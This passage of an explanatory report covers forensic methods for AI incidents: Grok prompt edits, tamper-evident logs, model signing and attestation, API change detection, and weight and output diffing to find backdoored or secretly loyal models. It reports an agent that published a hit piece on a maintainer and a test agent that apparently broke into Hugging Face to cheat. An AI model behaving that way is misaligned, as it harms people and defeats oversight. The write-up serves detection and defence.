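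Bargury couldn't say how the downloader got into the main branch, who set off the automation that created the tag, or whether atonaamz was an innocent colleague whose work the hacker used as cover. He asked AWS when the attacker took the token, how much access it gave, how long the repositories had been vulnerable, what AWS had asked GitHub to delete and how AWS had found the theft. Answering these questions requires login records, token records and build logs, which only AWS and GitHub have. In a later bulletin about a similar flaw, AWS (2026) said it had reviewed its build and cloud access logs and found that nobody else had exploited the flaw, but outsiders can't check that without the same logs.

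### Grok's prompt in 2025

The public could see the harmful replies from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, but not the edits that led to them. In the first case, in February 2025, Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* cites Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, who said that an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Trump spreading misinformation, and that xAI undid the change as soon as users pointed it out.

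The replies about "white genocide" in South Africa followed in May. According to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that answers users on X, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the edit had got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub with a log of changes, add checks to stop employees editing prompts without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock.

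Even the time in the statement is ambiguous. California is on daylight time in May, so 3:15 "PST" is 11:15 UTC if xAI meant it literally and 10:15 UTC if it meant local time in California. If the first off-topic reply was sent at 10:40 UTC, an edit made at 10:15 would be the likely cause, but one made at 11:15 could not be.

| Claim about the May incident | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations | Public replies on X |
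| An edit to the prompt caused this | xAI's statement, which fits the replies |
| Somebody made the edit at about 3:15 AM on 14 May | xAI's statement only |
| The edit was unauthorised and bypassed review | xAI's statement only |
| A particular person made it, for a particular reason | Nothing public: Neowin notes that xAI did not say who was responsible |
| Grok later ran on the prompts that xAI published | The texts are public, but only xAI can show that the bot used them |

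The third and fourth claims matter most for whether the alteration was deliberate, and xAI was investigating itself. The company could have supported them by releasing the old and new text with the upload record, even with the employee's name removed. Publishing the prompts afterwards helped less, because xAI promised to do so only from then on. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports that the published prompts included an instruction to be "extremely skeptical", which describes how the bot worked after the incident. Later investigators can still use these prompts as a reference version.

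Some people asked Grok what had happened. A model can often repeat its prompt, because the prompt is part of its input, but it normally has no access to the edit history and can generate a plausible but false account of it. Grok's answers may also have drawn on other people's guesses in posts on X. Soon after the May incident, Grok produced a reply questioning how many Jews the Nazis had killed, then another attributing the first to a programming error of 14 May. At least one news report credited that explanation to xAI, but The Decoder (2025) noted that the company had not clarified whether the reply was connected to the May incident. If a model gives the same wording for its prompt in many fresh conversations, that wording is probably in the prompt, but the model's account of who put it there and why is very weak evidence.

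In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot with its instructions, not the language model itself. It said the update had been live for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions that made Grok echo users' extremist posts. It also said it had identified the responsible lines by experiment, the same idea as removing a few lines at a time in a replay.

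By then Grok's prompt history was public. It showed that xAI had recently told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and that the company deleted this line once the trouble began. xAI blamed different lines. The public diff showed outsiders a plausible cause, but they had no way to test whether the deleted line was responsible.

### An instruction file that the agent could edit

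Some agents can rewrite their own instructions, in which case a diff doesn't show whether a person made the change. This problem arose in February 2026 with an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run autonomous agents on their own machines. According to the Longterm Wiki, its GitHub account dated from 31 January, and on 10 February it submitted a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Willison (2026) reported at the time that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

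Shambaugh began by building a timeline of the agent's public activity on GitHub, which he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, part of his account on The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack on him 8 hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but somebody could still have sent the agent a one-line order during those hours without leaving a trace on GitHub.

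He then asked the unknown operator to come forward with the history of SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality and principles. The agent had explained itself in a comment, but its explanation was as unhelpful as Grok's. The agent wrote that its operator had told it not to waste time on arguments, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this advice.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" (The Decoder, *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*). Shambaugh published the statement and the file in his next instalment (reproduced in the AI Incident Database, 2026, as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and to support free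 speech. It also instructed the agent not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, and allowed everything else. It contained no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of the usual tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

Shambaugh compared the file with OpenClaw's default version, which showed how the two differed but not who had written the new lines. The agent may have written some of them, since the file included an invitation to update it, and the operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared or changed. Shambaugh therefore had to judge by style. Some lines had spelling mistakes and sounded human, while others read like a model's writing. The agent had also posted a copy of the file, which matched the operator's except that it lacked the last several lines. The match makes it less likely that the operator invented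 the file, though the operator could have posted both copies.

Shambaugh put his conclusions in numbers:

- He gave 75% to the agent having written and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval. Either the operator had set up a combative personality, or the agent had drifted into one by editing its own file. He thought the truth was probably somewhere between the two.
- He gave 20% to the operator having ordered the attack, or having seen it coming and approved it. The operator was anonymous, could have made up the whole account and could have sent messages at any time.
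- He gave 5% to a person having written the post, or having prompted a chatbot for it by hand.

These are careful guesses by Shambaugh, the man the agent attacked, not calculated probabilities, and the evidence supports some better than others. The speed of the work, the factual errors and the style of the posts are all evidence against a human author. They are weaker evidence of whether the operator ordered the attack, because an agent following orders would have written just as fast and in the same style. On that question, Shambaugh's evidence was the agent's later apology, the absence of further attacks and the operator's denial.

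The operator's denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", between two clauses that deny any involvement. A "not" has probably dropped out, and Shambaugh read the passage as a denial, but an investigator would want to ask the operator again whether they told the agent what to say. The operator also admitted answering the agent's reports of comments with short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", and kept it running for six days after the attack.

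The operator's messages to the agent and the earlier versions of the file would probably have settled the question, and the companies whose models the agent used may have had both. OpenClaw's file told the agent to read its instruction files at the start of each session, so their text would normally have been part of the model's input, and successive logged inputs would show when each line first appeared. But the operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company had a complete record. An investigator would have needed to get logs from all of them before the logs expired.

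Hugging Face had a similar problem after an OpenAI agent under test broke into its systems in July 2026. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of a detailed timeline that Hugging Face published. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on the test, and says it inferred some of the agent's reasoning. A victim's logs can show what an agent did on the victim's systems, but OpenAI had the records of this agent's prompt, its permissions and any changes to them, because it had run the test on its own infrastructure.

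## Checking that the logs are complete and that the approved model was running

A person who can alter an agent can often alter its logs too. Edwards and colleagues imagine a hospital where an AI system that advises staff on which patients need surgery suddenly starts giving bad advice, and several patients die. Somebody may have replaced the whole model, and a single download command in the system logs might reveal this. But anyone with the administrator rights to replace the model could probably delete that log entry too.

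Investigators have to check the log before they rely on it. They also have to check that the model it names is the one that answered, because an entry such as "version 7" does not prove that version 7 was running.

### How hashes expose a changed entry

Suppose an agent's log has four entries:

1. 09:00: the server loads model version 7.
2. 09:40: the user "dana" switches off the filter on outgoing mail.
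3. 10:15: the agent emails the customer database to an outside address.
4. 10:30: an engineer revokes the agent's password.

Dana is an administrator and would like entry 2 to name somebody else. In an ordinary text file she can change the name, and the other entries will look exactly as they did before. A hash chain makes this harder by storing a hash with each entry, computed from that entry and the hash before it. If H is the hash function, the four hashes are

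h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
h4 = H(h3, entry 4)

Once Dana changes the name, entry 2 no longer matches h2. If she computes a new h2, she also has to recompute h3 and then h4. Recomputing all three takes a fraction of a second and makes the log internally consistent again, so nobody can detect the change from the chain if she controls every copy of it.

The hash chain becomes useful when someone outside Dana's control, such as an auditor or a customer, receives h4 as soon as the system computes it. Dana can't make a different log that ends in the same h4, because nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash under a modern hash function. The outsider's copy also reveals deletions. If Dana removes entry 4, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain ending in h3, and only someone who holds h4 will notice.

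With h4 alone, the outsider can tell that somebody changed the log but not where. If the outsider has received every hash in turn, the first mismatch is at h2, which points to entry 2. How often the system sends hashes also matters. If it sends the newest one once a day, an administrator can rewrite almost a day of entries before anyone outside has a hash to compare them with.

A Merkle tree hashes the entries separately, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

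a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)
p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)
root = H(p, q)

An edit to entry 2 changes b, p and the root, but not a, c, d or q. The outsider keeps the root. The company can then prove entry 2 was in the log without revealing the other entries. It hands over entry 2, a and q, and the investigator computes b, then p, then the root, and compares the root with the outsider's copy. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, since 2^20 is just over a million. With the chain above, the company would also have to hand over every later entry, which is a problem if the log contains customers' emails.

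A Git history works much like a hash chain, because each commit's identifier depends on the previous commit's identifier. In the Amazon Q case, the outside copy was GH Archive's list of identifiers.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that physically allows data to be written only once. They also mention blockchain storage, a hash chain with copies held by many parties, which Edwards and colleagues suggest for audit trails. Having separate parties hold the copies matters more than the technology, because a company that runs every machine in its own blockchain can still rewrite it.

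### Entries that are missing or false

Hashes can show that nobody changed an entry after the system recorded it, but not that the system recorded everything. If Dana turns logging off at 09:39 and on again at 09:41, the log will have three valid entries and no sign of a fourth. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the first entry after logging resumes gets the next number. A system could write an entry every ten seconds even when nothing happens, so that a two-minute gap would stand out. But there would be no gap if Dana had instead set the logger to ignore only her own account.

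The better check is to compare the log with records that the suspect doesn't control. The mail provider's records show how many messages the agent sent, and the model supplier's records show how many requests it charged for. If the supplier billed for 5,012 requests and the log lists 5,000, the investigator should ask about the other 12. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as the software repeating requests after a network error.

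Log entries can also be false when they are written, and a hash chain won't reveal this. If someone uses stolen credentials, the log records the credential owner's name. An altered scaffold could record the approved system prompt while sending the model a different one. The investigator might detect the substituted prompt by comparing the scaffold's log with the supplier's, as long as different people administer the two logs.

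### From the approved file to the running model

To find out what the server had stored as version 7, an investigator compares the hash of the weight file with the reference hash. Someone outside the administrator's control should also hold a copy of the reference hash, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the reference can make them match.

A digital signature makes such a replacement harder. The developer uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who swaps the file can't produce a valid signature for the new one without the secret key. Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence against a model swap is to sign checkpoints and verify their provenance at each stage of development. A model usually consists of many files, including weights and settings. Under the model signing specification of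 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, the signer lists the hash of every file and signs the list, so one signature covers them all.

A valid signature shows that somebody used the signing key, but not that the model is safe. An insider who controls the key can sign a poisoned model, and an old version keeps its valid signature even after the developer withdraws it over a serious flaw. Neither a hash nor a signature shows that the server loaded the signed file.

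Hardware attestation is meant to close this last gap. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or modify. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. If that software hashes the weights before using them, the signed statement can also cover the weights.

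*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this protection slows a model. The test used a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With one request at a time, the protected system produced 99 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per second instead of 117, about 15% fewer. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use, it produced 943 instead of 971, about 3% fewer. The wait for the first token was 9% to 16% longer. The slowdown could be different for the largest models, which need many chips working together.

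Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust answer to secret substitution, but the operator must be willing to offer it. Investigators also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody has to publish the correct hashes for the weights and for all the software that serves them. The signed statement must come from the machine that answered the request, because an operator could otherwise show a statement from a machine running the approved model and answer requests from another one. One solution is to end the customer's encrypted connection inside the attested environment, so that no other machine can read the request.

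Even with the correct file, the model can behave differently from the one the developer approved:

- Somebody may change the weights in memory after the server has loaded them. The file on disk still has the right hash. Attestation makes this harder because the administrator can't write to the protected memory, but the software running inside can, so investigators need to know what that software does.
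- The serving software may convert the weights to lower precision, which means storing each number with fewer digits to save memory and money. Cai and colleagues warn that this could affect a model's safety by accident. If the conversion happens during loading, the stored file still matches. If the operator saves the converted copy, its hash won't match the original even when nobody has done anything wrong, so developers should approve and hash each version they serve.
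- The operator may run the right weights with a different system prompt, temperature or filter. The hash of the weights doesn't cover any of these, so the signed statement should include them too.

| Check | What a match shows | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file | The file is identical to the reference version | The server used another file or changed the weights after loading them |
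| Signature | Somebody with the key approved these files | An insider misused the key, or the operator ran an old version |
| Attestation | The chip started the expected software, which loaded the expected weights | A fault in that software, settings outside the signed statement, or answers from another machine |

None of these checks would find a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer approved them. In that case the approved model was running, so the investigator has to examine the model itself.

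### Approvals and regular checks

Banerjee and Aarne propose that no new model should be deployed until several people have authorised it. Someone independent should then verify that the deployed model matches the checkpoint they approved. The log should record who approved the model, what tests they relied on and how they intended it to behave. The record of intended behaviour would be especially useful to an investigator, because people may disagree after an incident about what they meant to build. Requiring several approvals gives little protection against an executive if all the approvers work for that executive.

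They also want developers to compare the models they serve with reference hashes at regular intervals, ideally through hardware. If an attacker swaps the model for two days, starting at a random time, a weekly check has only a 2 in 7 chance of falling within the swap. Checks should therefore be much more frequent, and they should come at unpredictable times because an attacker who knows the schedule can avoid them altogether.

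These are proposals, and Banerjee and Aarne describe the area as significantly underdeveloped. They concede that many of the measures would slow developers' work, which makes companies less likely to adopt them. Customers can't check much for themselves either. An "AI bill of materials" lists what went into a model, such as its training data, its parent model and any later changes. Grác and Ukrop say in *Unpacking AI's black box* that there is no widely adopted standard for such lists, and that most users couldn't verify whether a list matched the model they received.

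Even an honest developer may not know exactly what its servers are doing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The faults made Claude's answers worse and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. An investigator should therefore check a developer's statement that the approved model was running.

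### What a customer can test from outside

Many customers can use the model only through an API, the interface their programs use to send prompts and receive answers. They can send the same prompts at different times and compare the answers, but they can't hash the weights or read the developer's logs.

Investigators can't confirm which model was running by comparing individual answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of the same models, with random word choice turned off, and the outputs never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't work either. Models could often name their family and developer but rarely their size or numerical precision, and a system prompt telling them to claim to be another model usually worked.

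Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead test whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, meaning that the model gives each possible answer with the same probability in both cases. The customer needs a set A from a trusted source, or from an earlier date, and a set B from the API under suspicion. The test takes two answers to the same prompt, lines them up and counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then computes

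D = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B).

If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and D is close to zero. To find out how large D could be by chance, the customer pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes D, repeating the split perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original, the difference is statistically significant.

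Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, and an average of 10 answers per prompt. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change such as lower precision or a hidden watermark in the text. It also usually detected further training. For example, training a model on computer code changed its Wikipedia continuations enough for the test to detect. This is encouraging for investigators, because retraining a model for one purpose may leave traces in its answers on unrelated subjects.

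They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's version differed from Meta's weights about as much as another company's model would have. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that alter a model's answers. Percy Liang, one of the three authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. He disclosed this, and the team published its code and data so others can check the result.

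Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same test. For smaller models converted to lower precision, the chance of detection stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, which is what false alarms alone would produce. The test worked better on larger models, but detection fell back to about 5% when only one answer in five came from the lower-precision copy and the rest from the original. The median of 77.4% is therefore a poor predictor of the chance of detection in any particular case.

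A customer who tests an unchanged API every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold reduces them but misses more real changes, so it's better to repeat the test with fresh answers after an alarm.

### Newer and cheaper tests

Some APIs return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of the top candidates for the next token and so contain much more information than the chosen token alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token and compare the average log probabilities from two dates. They tested this on 290 altered versions of five models, which they made by further training, adding random noise or removing weights.

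They measured success with AUC, the chance that the test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The log probability test scored 0.915 with ten answers from each date, against 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, and could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with 146 dollars for the older test. The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's API provided them in March 2025 but Anthropic's didn't.

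A later method needs only the model's output text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts where the two most likely first tokens of the answer are almost equally likely. With the temperature at zero, a model should always choose the most likely token, but on these prompts tiny variations in the calculation can change which token it chooses. If somebody changes the weights even slightly, the model usually chooses the same token every time. They find these prompts by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. They found at least one for between 73% and 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried, depending on how hard they searched.

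Each check then uses five of these prompts, three times each, because a single prompt would give too many false alarms. If the two tokens are equally likely, the chance that all three answers match is 2 × (1/2)^3, or one in four, even when nothing has changed. Averaging over five prompts reduces false alarms, and in their live trial Chauvin and colleagues counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight such changes. One matched the public changelog of Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. The cause of most of the others is unknown.

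*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks models to pick a letter, number or colour from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the counts form a kind of fingerprint. An audit sends each of five such prompts 50 times and compares the counts with 1,000 earlier answers per prompt from a trusted source. The researchers tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents per audit.

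The same counts can help identify the substitute. In simulations that resampled stored answers, 30 answers per prompt were enough to pick the right model from the list of candidates almost every time. When the operator sent half of the requests to the substitute, the estimate of that share was typically off by 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt, and by less than 2 with 500. The simulations assume that the share stays constant, but a dishonest operator could easily vary it.

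| Test | Answers needed per check | Reported result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250, up to 50 tokens each | Median detection 77.4%, false alarms 5% | Weak when only some answers come from the changed model |
| Log probabilities | 10, one token each | AUC 0.915 | Most APIs don't return log probabilities |
| Nearly tied prompts | 15, one token each | AUC about 0.9 | Not every endpoint has such prompts |
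| Miao and colleagues | 250, very short | Over 99.5% correct for four models | Changed settings also cause alarms |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Miao and colleagues looked for a completely different model, while the two AUC figures are for small changes to the same model, which are harder to detect and closer to what a saboteur would make. But the altered models in those two experiments had no planted backdoors, so it's still uncertain how well the tests would detect one.

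### What a detected change means

Miao and colleagues also changed models' settings without changing the models themselves. With small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on the answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer in lowercase or in a particular format, it passed at most 1%. These failures are false alarms for a customer checking whether a reseller has swapped the model, but they may not be for an investigator, because the altered system prompt could have caused the harm. The test can't distinguish a new prompt from new weights, so the investigator still needs the change logs.

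Innocent changes are also common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. If changes arrive at random, an endpoint has about a 17% chance of at least one change in any given month at the higher rate, and 6% at the lower. A change shortly before an incident is therefore a reason to look further, but weak evidence of tampering on its own.

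A passed test doesn't rule out a substituted or altered model either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, applied Gao and colleagues' test to three of them. It warns that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the reseller serves the right model. The test can't detect a backdoor that was present when the customer collected the first set of answers, because both sets would come from a backdoored model. An operator may also recognise the test prompts and send them to the approved model. Prompts that look like the customer's normal work are harder to recognise than a lone letter "x".

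The most useful result for an investigation is often the date of the change. A customer who was already testing every hour can narrow a change down to a few hours and ask the developer for the deployment records from that time. The customer also has saved answers that the developer's staff can't edit. Someone who begins testing only after the incident has no earlier answers to compare, unless the model's weights are public or a trusted supplier still serves the old version.

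## Comparing the suspect model with an earlier version

Comparing the suspect model with a reference version helps the investigator find out what the suspect model learned. The two share most of their knowledge, so the investigator only has to explain the differences. A replay may show that the harm came from the weights, and a mismatched hash may show that the weight file isn't the approved one, but neither shows what the model learned.

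Investigators can compare the two versions' outputs, weights or activations. Comparing outputs requires the least access, since investigators only need the probabilities each version gives to possible next tokens.

### Measuring how far the outputs differ

The investigator runs both versions on the same text and records the probability that each version assigns to every token in its vocabulary at every position. Neither version generates text, so the randomness that complicates replays has almost no effect.

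Suppose the text so far is "I have sent the". The reference version gives "report" 60%, "file" 30% and "invoice" 10%, while the suspect version gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) turns the difference into one number:

KL = Σ P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

- v is a token, and Σ means adding up the results for every token in the vocabulary.
- P(v) is the probability that the reference version gives to the token, and Q(v) is the suspect version's probability.
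- ln(P(v) / Q(v)) is the natural logarithm of their ratio. It is zero where the versions agree, positive where the suspect version gives the token less probability, and negative where it gives more.
- Multiplying by P(v) makes the tokens that the reference version considers likely count the most.

For the example, this gives

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.109 + 0 − 0.069 = 0.040.

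The total, in nats, is never negative and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The investigator averages this total over all positions in the text.

The divergence depends on which version comes first in the formula. Suppose the suspect version gives 50% probability to a token that the reference version gives only 0.01%, and all the other tokens shrink in proportion. The divergence is then about 0.7 nats with the reference version first and 3.9 with the suspect version first. Putting the suspect version first makes the calculation more sensitive to text that only the suspect version would write, so it's worth doing both.

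KL divergence also determines how much text it takes to tell two models apart. If the reference version writes a text, each token adds the KL divergence, on average, to the logarithm of the likelihood odds that this version wrote it rather than the suspect one. Lamerton and Roger measured 0.0043 nats per token between an ordinary 7-billion-weight model and their secretly loyal version of it. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or about 4.6, so it takes about 1,100 tokens (4.6 / 0.0043), or roughly 800 English words, to reach them on average. If the differences are small and evenly spread, one text of this length will typically give odds between 5 to 1 and 2,000 to 1.

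Investigators can therefore easily show that two models differ, but the divergence doesn't show what changed. A model that secretly favours a politician and one that has learned to use more commas could both score 0.0043. A low score doesn't rule out a harmful change either. Lamerton and Roger penalised divergence on ordinary chat messages during training and then measured it on the same kind of messages, so their figure is small partly by design. An average of 0.0043 could also come from a tiny shift at every token or from a shift of 4.3 nats at one token in a thousand, so investigators should look at the tokens with the largest divergence as well as the average.

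The most useful text to test is the transcript of the incident, which probably contains whatever triggered the harmful act. If both versions give the same probabilities throughout, including at the step where the agent sent the database, the reference version would have been just as likely to send it, and the change in the weights wasn't the cause. In practice, "the same" means no further apart than two runs of one version on different machines. If the versions diverge at that step, a legitimate update may still be responsible. Developers often change many things between releases, and a divergence of 0.0043 nats could easily go unnoticed among the differences those changes produce.

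### Finding the words that the suspect version favours

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the same kind of data to find out what a model learned in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. They work with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The procedure, with the settings they recommend, is:

1. Take 1,000 ordinary web texts and give the first 30 tokens of each to both versions, which makes 30,000 positions.
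2. At each position, subtract the reference version's logit from the suspect version's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose the most.
4. Count how often each token made this list, and read the most frequent ones.

A model trained on cake recipes gives a little extra weight to the word "cake", even in a text about football. The extra weight is usually too small to change what the model writes, but it adds up over thousands of positions.

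The hardest test was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained it to act on 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, such as that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and then to hide those beliefs. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52. "Kotlin", a programming language and the subject of one belief, was among the most raised tokens at about 15% of positions, and "chocolate" at about 12%. The results depended on the text used. Multilingual text raised colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and maths problems raised "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

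These matches are easier to make for someone who already knows the 52 beliefs. "Aluminum" and "sodium" were on the list because the model had learned to quote atomic numbers, but an investigator who saw only the words would be unlikely to guess that. Some tokens are noise. In a model that had learned to love cats, the programming fragment ";base" appeared at 11.4% of positions, almost as often as "cats" at 11.7%. Investigators can therefore use the list to find questions to ask the model, and Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps of an audit.

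Legitimate training can also put words on the list of top tokens. When Kocher and colleagues examined a Llama model that had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". Such words could push those from a planted behaviour off the list. A variant of the method sorts the raised tokens into groups that tend to rise together. For a model with two sets of false beliefs, about cake baking and about comments in computer code, it produced separate groups for baking and for code. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. These fragments could help an investigator recognise the documents later.

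The method as described counts only increases. If somebody trained away an agent's refusals, words such as "sorry" would lose weight and would not appear on the list. The investigator should therefore also run the comparison with the two versions swapped.

A simpler approach is to collect both versions' answers to many prompts and ask another language model to describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of this approach performed about as well as a method that reads the model's internal concepts, and usually described differences in more general terms. But the approach can only describe behaviour that appears in the answers.

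### Subtracting the weights

An investigator with both weight files can subtract one from the other. A model stores its weights in hundreds of tables of numbers called matrices, several in each layer. For each matrix, the difference is

D = W(suspect) − W(reference).

The investigator measures the size of D by squaring every number in it, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. Dividing this size by the same quantity for W(reference) makes large and small matrices comparable. Listing the results by layer shows where the change is.

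The overall size of the difference between the two models' parameters can reveal a swapped model. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) reports a small difference between a model and its fine-tuned version, but a clearly visible one between two small models with the same design that were trained separately. This suggests that if the difference is very large in every layer, the suspect model doesn't descend from the reference version.

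Investigators next check the rank of D, the number of independent patterns needed to build it. In a matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9), every row is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1. A real difference is seldom exactly low-rank because of rounding errors, so investigators use a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, which splits D into separate patterns and gives the strength of each. If 16 patterns are strong and thousands are close to zero, the rank is effectively 16.

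A low-rank change is simple compared with the matrix it altered. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, but a change of rank 16 can be described with 131,072, less than 1% as many. Long training on varied data would normally produce a change of higher rank, so a small, low-rank change suggests that someone trained the model briefly for one purpose, as a saboteur might.

However, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method of honest fine-tuning, produces the same result. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, whose rank the developer sets in advance. Developers use it because it takes less computing power than training all the weights. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models had adapters of rank 16. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, used rank 1 to plant behaviour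 that a secret trigger activates and rank 8 to teach models harmless news stories. The researchers chose the rank in each case, so it is better evidence of the training method than of its purpose.

| Pattern in the weight difference | Innocent explanation | Explanation that involves tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank | Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA | A planted behaviour, trained in the same way |
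| Large in a few layers and zero elsewhere | Training that kept the other layers fixed | A direct edit of selected weights |
| Small, in every matrix, with no clear pattern | Conversion to lower precision | Random noise added to make the model worse |
| Large in every matrix | A new model under an old name | A swap for somebody else's model |

Investigators can check D against a change log that records the method of fine-tuning. If the log lists the last update as a conversion to lower precision but D has rank 8, somebody also trained the model.

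### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel and colleagues tried to describe weight differences in plain language. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained another adapter on 4,660 of them. When they added this adapter to an altered model and asked "What topic were you trained on?", the model was supposed to name the hidden topic, even without the code.

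They tested the extra adapter on the 100 remaining topics, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 4.76 on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. Without the adapter, the altered model scored 1.21 when asked directly and 1.38 when asked 20 general questions. With the adapter, the average was still 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character at a random place in the message, even though the adapter had not been trained on invisible characters.

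The method has two serious limits for an investigator. First, an adapter trained to report the trigger, a secret code, failed on all 100 examples for each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to work backwards from a behaviour to its trigger than to find the behaviour, though they call this partly speculative. Second, the method didn't transfer to another kind of change. The adapter trained to report hidden topics scored 1.25 on models that had learned news stories, and the one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics.

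An investigator would therefore have to guess what kind of alteration to look for and build thousands of examples of it before asking the question. The answer would also need confirmation, because it is only a model's output. If the answer includes a topic, the investigator can check whether that topic appears in Diff Mining's word list or the incident's transcript.

### Reading the difference in activations

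Comparing two models' activations is the main form of model diffing, the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that very simple measurements can reveal a lot:

1. Give both versions 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the suspected change.
2. Record the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens of each text.
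3. Subtract the reference version's activations from the suspect version's, and average the result for each of the five positions.
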